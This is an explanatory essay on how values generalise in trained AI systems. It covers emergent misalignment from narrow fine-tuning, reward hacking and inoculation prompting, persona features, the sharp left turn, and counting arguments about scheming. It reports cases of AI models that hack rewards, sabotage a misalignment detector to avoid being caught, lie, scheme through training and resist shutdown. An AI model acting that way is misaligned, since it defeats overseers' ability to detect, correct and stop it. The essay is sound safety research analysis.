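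The correlation is strong, but it comes from averages over groups of up to twenty prompts at the best-performing layer of each network, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate. More importantly, distance does not predict whether a dataset will cause any harm. The insecure-code dataset and its secure control contain the same requests, so every prompt is equally far from both. The method can predict where misalignment will be worst once someone knows that it will occur, so Betley and colleagues could not have foreseen their result with it alone.

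Li and colleagues also show that the format of training examples affects misalignment, as well as their content. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as conversations in which someone asks for advice. In every case the programming format produced less misalignment than the advice format, by an average of 52.5%. Medical, financial and sporting datasets may therefore produce high rates of misalignment partly because their examples resemble the questions researchers use for testing.

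Their third result is that these datasets can push a model in different directions, whereas Soligo and colleagues had found that different fine-tunes converged on the same representation of general misalignment. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. A monitor that checks for one known direction could therefore miss misalignment from a different source.

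*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would learn the narrow rule under a different learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the weight updates changes during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it, which might move a network out of one solution and into another. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and clearly better behaviour on general questions. They found no meaningful differences, and the small ones shrank as they tested on more questions. The study used only one model and one dataset, but the result agrees with the claim that ordinary training has difficulty finding the narrow solution.

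Zhang and colleagues also found that where misalignment appears depends partly on the model before fine-tuning. Its activations for a question at that stage explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. Another of their results raises doubts about the original controls. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. Fine-tuning on good material may weaken earlier safety training a little, and researchers without a matched control would count this as emergent misalignment.

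In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report a large comparison with such controls. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. They excluded any item on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, and tracked coherence and general ability to avoid counting a model as misaligned when it had only become less coherent or capable. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

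Training on narrowly harmful answers therefore does make models behave worse on unrelated subjects, and training on good answers to the same prompts generally does not. The exact rates of misbehaviour are less informative. Domingues and colleagues point out that these rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the thresholds used, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. One weakness of their comparison is that they trained each model only once on each dataset.

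### Reward hacking and the wording of the prompt

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately assembled the harmful examples, but training can also produce such examples unintentionally. One way this happens is through reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated, for example by writing a program that passes the automatic tests without solving the problem. A model that does this during reinforcement learning creates its own examples of cheating, which training then reinforces.

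Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to hack rewards could lead to much broader misalignment. The Decoder describes one test in which researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, apparently to avoid being caught. Training the model on human ratings of its answers only partly worked. It then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

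Anthropic had more success by telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the flaw is acceptable in this setting, a method now known as inoculation prompting. The model still learns the hack but develops much less of the wider misalignment. But strictly forbidding hacks made models more likely to lie and sabotage. If the prompt forbids cheating and training rewards it anyway, the model learns to disobey and get away with it, whereas if the prompt allows cheating, the model is following instructions when it writes the same program.

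This is the same contrast as in the insecure-code experiment, where a request for teaching material made the flawed code harmless. Rewriting the prompt is also practical, because it is easier than finding every flaw in thousands of automatic tests. But developers need to know roughly which kind of cheating to mention. Anthropic also found that the effect sometimes weakened with more passes through the training data.

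*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates the finding in a simple, publicly available environment where models learn to hack rewards, with four or five training runs for each condition. Reward hacking again increased misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which puts an explicit instruction in the prompt, and training in environments made robust to hacking both reduced it. The researchers also tried to achieve the same protection by first training the model on synthetic documents meant to instil a belief. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief, but hacking still made it more misaligned.

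### Does fine-tuning choose a character?

A popular explanation that connects these results is what researchers at Anthropic call the persona selection model. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, because it has to predict what each would write next. Later training gets it to act mostly as one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this hypothesis, narrow fine-tuning makes the model more likely to act like whichever characters would have written the new examples.

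A simple calculation shows why the request matters so much on this account. Suppose that a helpful assistant would hide a security flaw in one reply out of a hundred, and a malicious one in half. Each example of a hidden flaw then multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 50. Even if those odds start at a million to one against, four examples raise them to about six to one in favour. But if the user asks for the flaw, both characters will supply it, so the examples don't change the odds.

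Real models don't change nearly so fast. Five hundred examples had little effect, and GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably after 6,000. The hypothesis can describe the direction of the change, but fine-tuning doesn't update a model's choice of character as probability theory prescribes.

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from models' internal activations. Researchers at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activation associated with quotations from morally questionable characters, that became stronger in misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four openly available models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and assistant identity. Amplifying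 single features made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models restored nearly normal behaviour.

That experiment shows that these features can cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning relies on features the model already had. The researchers identified a small set of directions related to character in a model before fine-tuning, and found that four unrelated domains shared it. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead only reduced the rate to 26.6%.

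This can still be consistent with the unrelated directions that Li and colleagues found for medical advice and insecure code. A set of several directions has room for many different ones, just as north and east are unrelated directions on the same map. Training on two datasets could use the same general notion of character and still push the model towards different characters.

Some behavioural evidence supports that reading. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one model on six datasets produced distinct characters, which also described themselves differently. Asking a model whether it is aligned therefore detects some kinds of harmful training better than others. Betley's team may have been lucky that a self-rating of 40 alerted them.

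Another result from Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single evil character. They compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models became less harmful as prompts moved away from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 on this set of prompts, while the instructed models showed no consistent pattern (−0.08). If fine-tuning simply replaced the assistant with an evil character, the fine-tuned models should have been harmful however far the prompts were from the training data. A defender could reasonably reply that fine-tuning changes the balance between characters by different amounts in different contexts, but this makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless someone can predict those amounts.

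Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, as well as shifting it towards darker ones. Such damage would help explain why misaligned models are often erratic, giving a friendly answer and a murderous one to the same question. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead emphasises the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because base models, which have had no safety training, also show emergent misalignment.

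If the characters come from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change what fine-tuning can select, but the evidence for this is mixed. Vetter and colleagues found human-written documents that matched the misaligned features. Training on those documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did, probably because a question and answer shows the assistant itself behaving badly, while a document only shows that somebody did. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning whatever they had learned about AI in pretraining.

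On balance, there is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning uses representations the model already had, and that these are related to character. The evidence that a single, identifiable villainous persona takes over is much weaker. "Character" may be a convenient name for a set of habits that usually occur together in human writing but that fine-tuning can separate.

### Predicting how one value shifts others

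Most developers train their models on lists of good values and want to know what else this training will change. Even good values can have bad side effects. Training for warmth and empathy, for example, has made models more sycophantic and considerably less accurate. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of such effects.

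Researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a written alignment target, and four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each of 49 values, they trained a separate copy of each model to follow that value alone, once by showing it pairs of better and worse responses and once by having it imitate good ones. They then tested each copy on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions and the model has to choose.

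Let a be the original model's score for a value, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on some other value. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

If training on honesty raises a model's fairness score from 0.6 to 0.8, this closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so G is 0.5. If the score falls to 0.3, G is −0.5. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns, or more than 3,000 entries, for each model and training method.

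Liu and colleagues wanted to predict the effects in the table before training. They first used a standard language tool to measure how similar the written descriptions of two values were, and correlated this similarity with the effect that training on one value had on the other. The correlation was 0.05, which is almost useless for prediction. They then gave the untrained model examples of responses that supported or opposed each value, and compared the activations these produced. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45.

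Looking inside the network explains only part of the difference. Applying a text-similarity tool to examples of behaviour instead of descriptions improved the correlation substantially, though it remained below that of the best activation-based methods. A value's name or philosophical definition seems to matter less for generalisation than what acting on it looks like. This may partly explain why experts failed to foresee emergent misalignment. "Insecure code" and "contempt for humanity" have little in common as descriptions, but a malicious assistant might produce both.

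A correlation of 0.45 means that the predicted ranking accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the real one (0.45² ≈ 0.2). No method based on similarity could have achieved a perfect score, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse. Liu and colleagues estimate the ceiling for such methods at 0.89, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

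The predictions also helped estimate how robustly a model would hold a set of values. The researchers made 64 alignment targets of six values each and trained a model on each target. They then inserted a response that violated the target into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values or kept violating them. Models whose six values had similar activations tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions had no significant relation to robustness. Developers could use this to compare candidate lists of values before training, although a list of very similar values may be easy to learn partly because it leaves out important conflicts between values.

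The four models also represented the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their patterns of similarity. This suggests that findings from a small open model may apply to others. But all four come from two model families, and the study mostly trained one value at a time on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

For safety, the largest limitation is probably the use of rank correlation to measure success. It gives every pair of values the same weight, so a method could predict thousands of mild effects fairly well and miss the one combination that makes a model dangerous. It is useful to predict that a model trained for patience will also become somewhat kinder. But nobody has shown that the same method would have predicted a harder case, such as a model that recommends poisoning someone after being trained on sloppy code.

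## Whether values generalise as far as abilities

The CoinRun agent's abilities generalised further than its goal. Some researchers expect the same from much more capable AI systems, with far worse consequences, while others think that values generalise at least as well as abilities. Developers want to use advanced systems for work that the systems cannot practise in training. A system that becomes incompetent at such work is much less dangerous than one that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

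### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares gives the best-known pessimistic account in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that some AI system will eventually master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, and that the good behaviour it showed in training will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The system would not have to redesign itself for this to happen. Humans, who can't rewrite their own brains, reached the moon even though evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering.

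Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and gives correct answers to moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities improve rapidly outside its training. What it learned about judging evidence still works there, but it is no longer willing to let people switch it off.

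His explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning, just as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. Learning enough of these lessons leads a system to general competence. But general competence is compatible with almost any goal, and Soares sees nothing similar that would lead a system to the goals people want. He also expects competence to undo some of the training. A system can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running, so one that plans well has a reason to overcome a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

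### Why ability may be easier to train

Greater ability improves a system's score in almost any training environment, but good values may do so only in an environment that designers have built very precisely. Designers never fully know what they have built, because labels contain errors, programs contain bugs, and systems find strategies that nobody considered. Systems still gain ability despite such mistakes. If someone accidentally replaces a model's weather records with Spanish Wikipedia, for example, the model will learn less about the weather but will still know more than it did before. Even deceiving a supervisor can make a system more capable, if the deception takes skill.

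The same mistakes can make training work against good values. Suppose human raters compare answers in 1,000 conversations and prefer the honest answer in 970 and a flattering one in 30. A model that is always honest gives the preferred answer 970 times, while a model that gives raters whatever they like does so all 1,000 times. Both models need to understand the questions, so all 1,000 ratings reward ability. In CoinRun, the intended goal earned as much reward in training as its rival. Here the intended goal, honesty, earns less, and more ratings of the same kind add to the evidence against it.

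However, training does not always find the best-scoring solution. The maze agent, for example, went to the corner instead of the cheese. Identifying which 30 raters want flattery takes a more complicated rule than honesty does, so a bias towards simplicity could keep a model honest for a long time. The argument that a model will learn to exploit raters' errors is strongest when those errors follow a simple pattern, such as a general preference for agreeable answers.

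If good values had a common core, as abilities do, models that did well on one alignment test should also do well on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI checked this for the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). The average rank correlation between pairs of alignment tests was only 0.107. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. There seems to be a weak common core, though noisy tests would also lower these figures.

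The same researchers then tried to strengthen it by replacing 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, this model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside this dataset, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on programming tasks.

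Good behaviour can spread from narrow training, much as harmful behaviour does in emergent misalignment. This finding is the best evidence here against the view that every value needs its own precisely designed training. But it comes from a developer testing its own models, partly with internal tests. The comparison also holds the amount of training fixed, so it cannot show what happens when abilities suddenly grow.

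Comparing successive models addresses that question more directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores on the beneficial traits they measured rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, although openness to correction remained one of the weaker traits. The optimists' view would gain support if values kept pace with ability through many such steps, while Soares's would gain support if a capable new model suddenly lost well-established good behaviour. The rise is mildly encouraging, but each model also had new training, so it doesn't show that the old values would have persisted without that training as abilities grew.

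Soares would not count the rise as evidence against his view, because he expects scores on alignment tests to improve until the sharp left turn happens. He admits that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may have no reason to change their minds until it is too late. He says he could change his own mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He can't specify the thresholds in advance, which makes the prediction hard to test.

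### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken desires

A capable system may also repair its own errors of ability but not its errors of value. Suppose a model's training data happened to contain many logarithms that begin with the digit 2, and the model learned to expect that digit. It later uses a wrong logarithm in a simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm. When the program fails or the results contradict each other, the model looks for the error, finds the logarithm and recalculates it without relying on the habit. It does this without being retrained, because the error interferes with its goal of making the simulation work.

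Suppose that raters' weakness for flattery taught a model to value both being nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice the second desire, but nothing in the world conflicts with it the way the bridge conflicted with the logarithm. Whether the model tries to remove the desire depends on what else it wants. It might decide to drop either desire or merge the two into something new.

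A model that wanted above all to have the values its trainers intended would treat the desire for dependence as an error. But they would first have to train it to have exactly that goal, which is the same kind of problem.

The difference between beliefs and desires is real but partly a matter of degree. The world corrects a false belief only if the error hinders the system. A model that misjudges how users feel a month after talking to it may never get evidence of its mistake. People can supply the correction that the world does not, as long as they watch the system and can still retrain it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to how much supervision people imagine. Those who imagine close supervision tend to expect values to generalise as far as abilities, while those who imagine a system learning by itself for long periods tend not to. His own conclusion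 is mostly pessimistic.

Long unsupervised runs would therefore be a good test. The pessimists' argument would gain support if models' conduct drifted while their skills improved, and lose support if models detected their own lapses and returned to the intended values. Liu and colleagues' experiment with inserted violations was a small version of this test, but its models had trained on the intended values, so it did not show whether a model with a flawed value would correct that value.

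### The comparison with evolution

Pessimists often support their case with human history. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives). Soares points out that our ancestors ate and had sex because they enjoyed it, and could not have reasoned about fitness. Their descendants can, but understanding fitness didn't make them want it, and they invented condoms, which let people have sex without conceiving.

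People try to correct abilities that no longer suit their surroundings. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape from a tiger but is a nuisance in a mathematics exam, so students learn to calm themselves. But few people see their interest in sex without reproduction as a fault they should correct.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that this compares the wrong things. Evolution selects genomes, and a genome sets up a learning process, as training code does for an AI. A person's learned desires lie in the connections between brain cells, which correspond to a network's weights. Children do not inherit those connections from their parents. Modern humans are therefore new copies of a learner, trained from the start on different experiences, rather than a system that trained in the Stone Age and then met a new environment. Two learners trained on different data will usually differ more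 than one learner does between two settings.

Pope gives ice cream as an example. The genome builds a brain that finds sugar and fat rewarding. When a child eats ice cream, the reward circuits respond, and the child wants more. The child has come to like what it was rewarded for eating, so no value has generalised strangely. Pope concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He accepts that this may not be easy, since developers often use learned reward models whose behaviour they don't fully know. He adds that evolution couldn't attach a reward to genetic fitness because our ancestors had no concept of it, whereas a language model has concepts of human values during training. The genome's limited capacity is another difference between evolution and AI training.

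These objections greatly weaken evolution as evidence about what one trained network will do in a new setting. The example still shows that a capable mind can understand what produced its desires without adopting that as its goal, but not how often this would happen to a mind whose training had directly rewarded the right concept. Soares grants that people who foresee the difficulty have a better chance than natural selection had, and Byrnes also thinks the usual comparison with evolution is poor, so the pessimistic case does not depend on that comparison.

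Pope's own standard for relevant evidence is how a single trained system behaves on new inputs. The CoinRun agent is such a case, and it supports the pessimists. But adding a few varied levels to its training greatly improved its behaviour, and the agent was tiny and had no prior concept of what its designers wanted.

### Judging and doing

Pope has also argued, with Nora Belrose, that AI is easier to control than people are, because developers can read and alter every weight in a network and run as many controlled experiments on it as they like, while parents and employers can influence a brain only from outside. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, the figure Byrnes discusses in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Soares, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, replies that having the weights is very different from understanding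 them, and that research into what they mean is slow.

That research would support Pope and Belrose's position if it let developers reliably find and remove an unwanted goal. The results so far are mixed. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, removing directions from a model's activations prevented the misalignment in one case and made it worse in another.

Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that values should generalise better than abilities, because judging a result is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and young children know when things are not going as they want long before they can do much about it. In AI training, the reward model that judges answers is often a small addition to a large language model, and it works well without much effort from developers. Language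 models also learn a great deal about values from ordinary text, where people discuss them constantly.

Millidge's argument from uncertainty is especially relevant to unfamiliar situations. A judge can rate any situation it doesn't recognise as bad, and the system will usually be safe if it then does nothing. A planner has no such default, because it has to find the particular actions that work.

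Much of this is compatible with the pessimistic view. Soares expects models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, but thinks this is little evidence of what they will want. Millidge's reasons support the claim that a system will be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones, but give less support to the claim that this judgement will control its actions. He admits that he doesn't fully understand how to put values into the part of a system that acts from habit rather than by planning.

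Strong search can also make a usually accurate judge unreliable for choosing plans. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans a planner proposes is harmful but mistakenly gets a perfect mark, and no good plan gets a perfect mark. If the planner proposes a single plan, the chance that it is one of those harmful plans is 0.1%. If it proposes 1,000 independent plans and carries out the one with the highest mark, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases. Millidge recognises this danger when a system directly optimises against a weaker reward model without restraint.

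Researchers could test the two views against each other by giving the same increasingly unfamiliar tasks to both reward models and the systems they train. Millidge expects the reward models to remain reliable for longer. It would also help to compare what a model says is right with what it does when it has to act. Training on human ratings improved Anthropic's reward-hacking model only in conversation, which suggests that a model's words and actions can differ. But that model had learned to cheat, so it does not show how large the gap is in ordinary models.

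### Counting goals

Another argument for pessimism is that many goals fit any given training, so training is unlikely to produce the intended one. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming gives a careful version of this argument. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because doing so will help it pursue some other goal later. A model that earns high reward honestly needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, in which we should give scheming substantial weight because a model could become a schemer in many ways, unless there is some reason why training would avoid it.

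Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, similarly argues that it takes less information to specify a model that can care about anything at all and still do well in training, so training has to fix fewer details to produce it.

Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions agree with all the training examples. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong, yet the network generalised. Networks are able to represent such bad functions, so an inability to represent them can't be the explanation. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks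 that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new cases, while ordinary training on the same data led to 98.5% accuracy.

This defeats any argument that gives equal probability to every function that fits, for the reasons discussed with the no-free-lunch theorems. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle to show that "equal probability" can also mean several things. In the puzzle, we draw a line at random across a circle and work out the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle, and 1/2 if we choose a random radius and then a random point on it for the midpoint. Likewise, the share of harmful goals depends on whether we count goals, programs or settings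 of a network's weights.

Critics of Belrose and Pope answered that a sensible count gives simple solutions more weight. Such a count correctly predicts that networks will learn addition, but it may still favour schemers. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a solution's weight, as in Solomonoff induction. If the intended goal takes 40 bits to describe, its weight is 2⁻⁴⁰. If a disposition to scheme takes 20 bits, it can then be combined with any long-term goal. With a suitable code, the weights of all such goals add up to 1, so schemers together have a weight of 2⁻²⁰, far more than the intended goal's. Different assumed lengths could reverse this result.

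| Bits for the disposition to scheme | Bits for the intended goal | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | About a million to one for a schemer |
| 50 | 40 | About a thousand to one for the intended goal |
| 20 | 10 | About a thousand to one for the intended goal |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each side has to assume. Pessimists have to assume that a model needs to learn little to scheme and much more to adopt the intended goal. They can argue that a very capable system already plans ahead and understands its training, so it has little more to learn before it can scheme. Optimists can argue that pretraining has already taught the model what people mean by helpfulness, so training only needs to make that its goal, as in the last row. Belrose and Pope also suggest that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour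 abruptly when it finds an opportunity. They argue for this only briefly, and a bias observed in ordinary tasks may not extend to long-term goals. Their estimate that scheming has at most a 0.1% chance of emerging by itself seems much too confident on this evidence.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training could fill in many ways. They think talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour. A frog snaps at flies and also at small black dots, and they see no hidden fact about which of these it is after. On their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters in practice. This is a reasonable account of a frog in its usual pond, but it is less reassuring about new situations. To predict how the frog will respond to black pellets, we need to know which rule its behaviour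 follows, whatever we call its goal. The successful addition network was also tested on new problems of the same kind as its training problems, so its success is weak evidence about settings that differ systematically from training.

Repeated training can test the counting argument. If training picked goals almost at random from a large collection, separate runs of the same procedure should end with very different goals. Liu and colleagues instead found that four models represented values in similar ways, and emergent misalignment appears in many different models. Both findings suggest strong shared biases, though such biases can still lead every run to the same wrong goal.

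Developers may also be able to change the bias. Anthropic trained two models on different sets of documents before fine-tuning. One set explained a preference for certain cheeses by the value of affordability, and the other by support for America. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of cheese preferences, and each model generalised to the value in its own documents. A cheese preference is very different from a plan to escape human control, but the result shows that the prior over values depends partly on earlier training, so counting possible goals could not have predicted which value each model would learn.

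This supports a point about animals in *Counting arguments in AI safety*. Most possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse might give it no legs, yet evolution produces clever animals with legs quite readily. It is still unknown whether training can select as reliably for safe goals. According to the essay, counting gives some reason for concern, but less when the count doesn't reflect how developers actually train systems.

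Scheming is hard to observe. Finding well-documented schemers that arose without any training towards deception would support Carlsmith and Hubinger. Models passing tests is weaker evidence for the other side, because a competent schemer would pass them too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current systems generalise, and argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that systems with strange inner drives might still be safe enough. But in *Giving AIs safe motivations* he says the central difficulty is that no test is both safe and direct. The most informative experiment would give a powerful system a real opportunity to take control, which nobody could do safely.

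## When regularity in training justifies trust

If no test of a powerful AI system is both safe and direct, developers have to judge the system partly by how it learned. Psychologists face a similar problem with human experts, whose intuitions people often have to accept or reject before anyone knows the outcome. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition is often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose intuition was very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two agreed that intuition deserves trust on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

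Nurses in neonatal intensive care units can meet both conditions. Some could tell a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but detailed interviews revealed the cues they used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect that information. Regular environments can still involve a lot of chance, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but their skill improves their results over time.

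Kahneman and Klein do not count an expert's confidence as evidence that a judgment is right, because people often feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. They also found that expertise is usually patchy. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly, so a good record at one task is weak evidence of skill at another.

### Kind and wicked environments

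The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for environments that teach the wrong lessons. His best example is an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease himself. The resulting illnesses confirmed his intuitions every time.

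Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, separate the regularity of a task from the quality of its feedback. Chess has both reliable patterns and clear feedback. A roulette wheel also gives fast, accurate feedback, but its results have no pattern to learn. Typhoid, unlike roulette, does have early signs, which the doctor could have learned if his own hands hadn't infected the patients he examined.

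Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later defined a learning environment as kind if the information in it closely matches the information in the setting where people apply what they have learned, and wicked if the two don't match. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) applies this idea to engineering. He quotes Anatoly Dyatlov, an engineer at Chernobyl, who asked how the reactor's operators could have compensated for design errors they didn't know about. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in that defence, but it is true that experience cannot prepare people for a danger it never included.

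Training can give an AI system misleading feedback, as when raters reward flattery. It can also fail to match the conditions in which the system is used, as when a cow detector trained only on images of cows on grass is shown a cow on sand.

### From experts to machines

Kahneman and Klein were writing about people, so applying their conditions to trained networks extends their work. *Sage Against the Machine*, a 2019 essay from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, did this for deep reinforcement learning. It compared Kahneman's conditions with four that Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind had given for the method to work well: a well-defined reward, plenty of relevant data, clearly separated episodes and the freedom to try different actions. The two lists are similar, but the essay's match between regular environments and clear episodes is doubtful, because each spin of a roulette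 wheel is a clear episode with an unpredictable outcome.

The CoinRun agent is a good test of the extension. Its environment was regular, its reward was immediate and unambiguous, and it had a great deal of practice. It became skilful, as the conditions would predict, but it used that skill to run past the coin. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help predict whether a learner will become skilful, but applying them takes its aims for granted. That is reasonable for a nurse, since nobody doubts that she wants the baby to live.

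Good experts also notice when a case fits no familiar pattern, which Kahneman and Klein consider a sign of real expertise. A standard network computes an answer even when the input is unfamiliar. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, illustrate this with a curve fitted through eleven points near a parabola. The curve follows the parabola closely where points are dense and departs from it where there is a gap, but nothing marks its values there as guesses. Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty can help, though they require extra computation and don't catch every confident mistake.

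The errors can also occur where people least expect them. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model that was asked about a surgeon whom the question identified as a boy's father. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the answer to a well-known riddle about the assumption that surgeons are men. The web contains many versions of that riddle. A person who can solve it can normally also read the simpler question, so we would take success on the riddle as evidence of success on the simpler question. That inference relies on knowing how people think and is much weaker for a machine.

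### Stability and coverage

"Regularity" can refer to stability or coverage. Stability is the degree to which the relations between cues and right actions stay the same from training to use. Coverage is the degree to which the situations a system meets in use have counterparts in training.

When an image classifier fails to recognise a cow on sand, the only problem is coverage. The right label is still "cow", but the training pictures didn't include a cow on a beach. Suppose instead that a company trains an email filter to block newsletters, then sells it to a firm whose staff want to read them. The firm's emails may be exactly the same as those in training, so coverage would be excellent, but the right action has changed.

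A system can learn a rule only if the rule holds consistently during training. However, in a very uniform environment, like CoinRun's training levels, other rules hold just as consistently. Designers therefore want training in which the intended rule continues to hold when the others fail.

More data cannot replace this variety. If the intended rule and a substitute give different answers in one training situation out of 10,000, the chance that training includes no such situation is 37% with 10,000 independent examples and only about 0.005% with 100,000. If the two rules never differ in training, no number of examples can distinguish them. Even when some examples distinguish them, training may not select the intended rule, as the maze agent showed.

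### How much variety is enough

Small experiments can measure how much variety a network needs. Carroll and colleagues' transformers either memorised their training tasks or learned ridge regression. The experiment's design came from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the network's weights.

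In the main comparison, Raventós and colleagues trained every network on 128 million sequences and varied only the number of different tasks used to generate them. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks did almost as well as possible on those tasks but badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their performance on new tasks approached that of ridge regression.

The researchers then added more sequences without adding tasks. The extra data moved the networks towards memorising when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above. More training of the same kind can therefore make a system either worse or better at new tasks, depending on how varied the training already is. The threshold was lower for a smaller network, at about 2,900 tasks, and it also fell when the researchers used stronger weight decay, a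 form of regularisation that keeps weights small.

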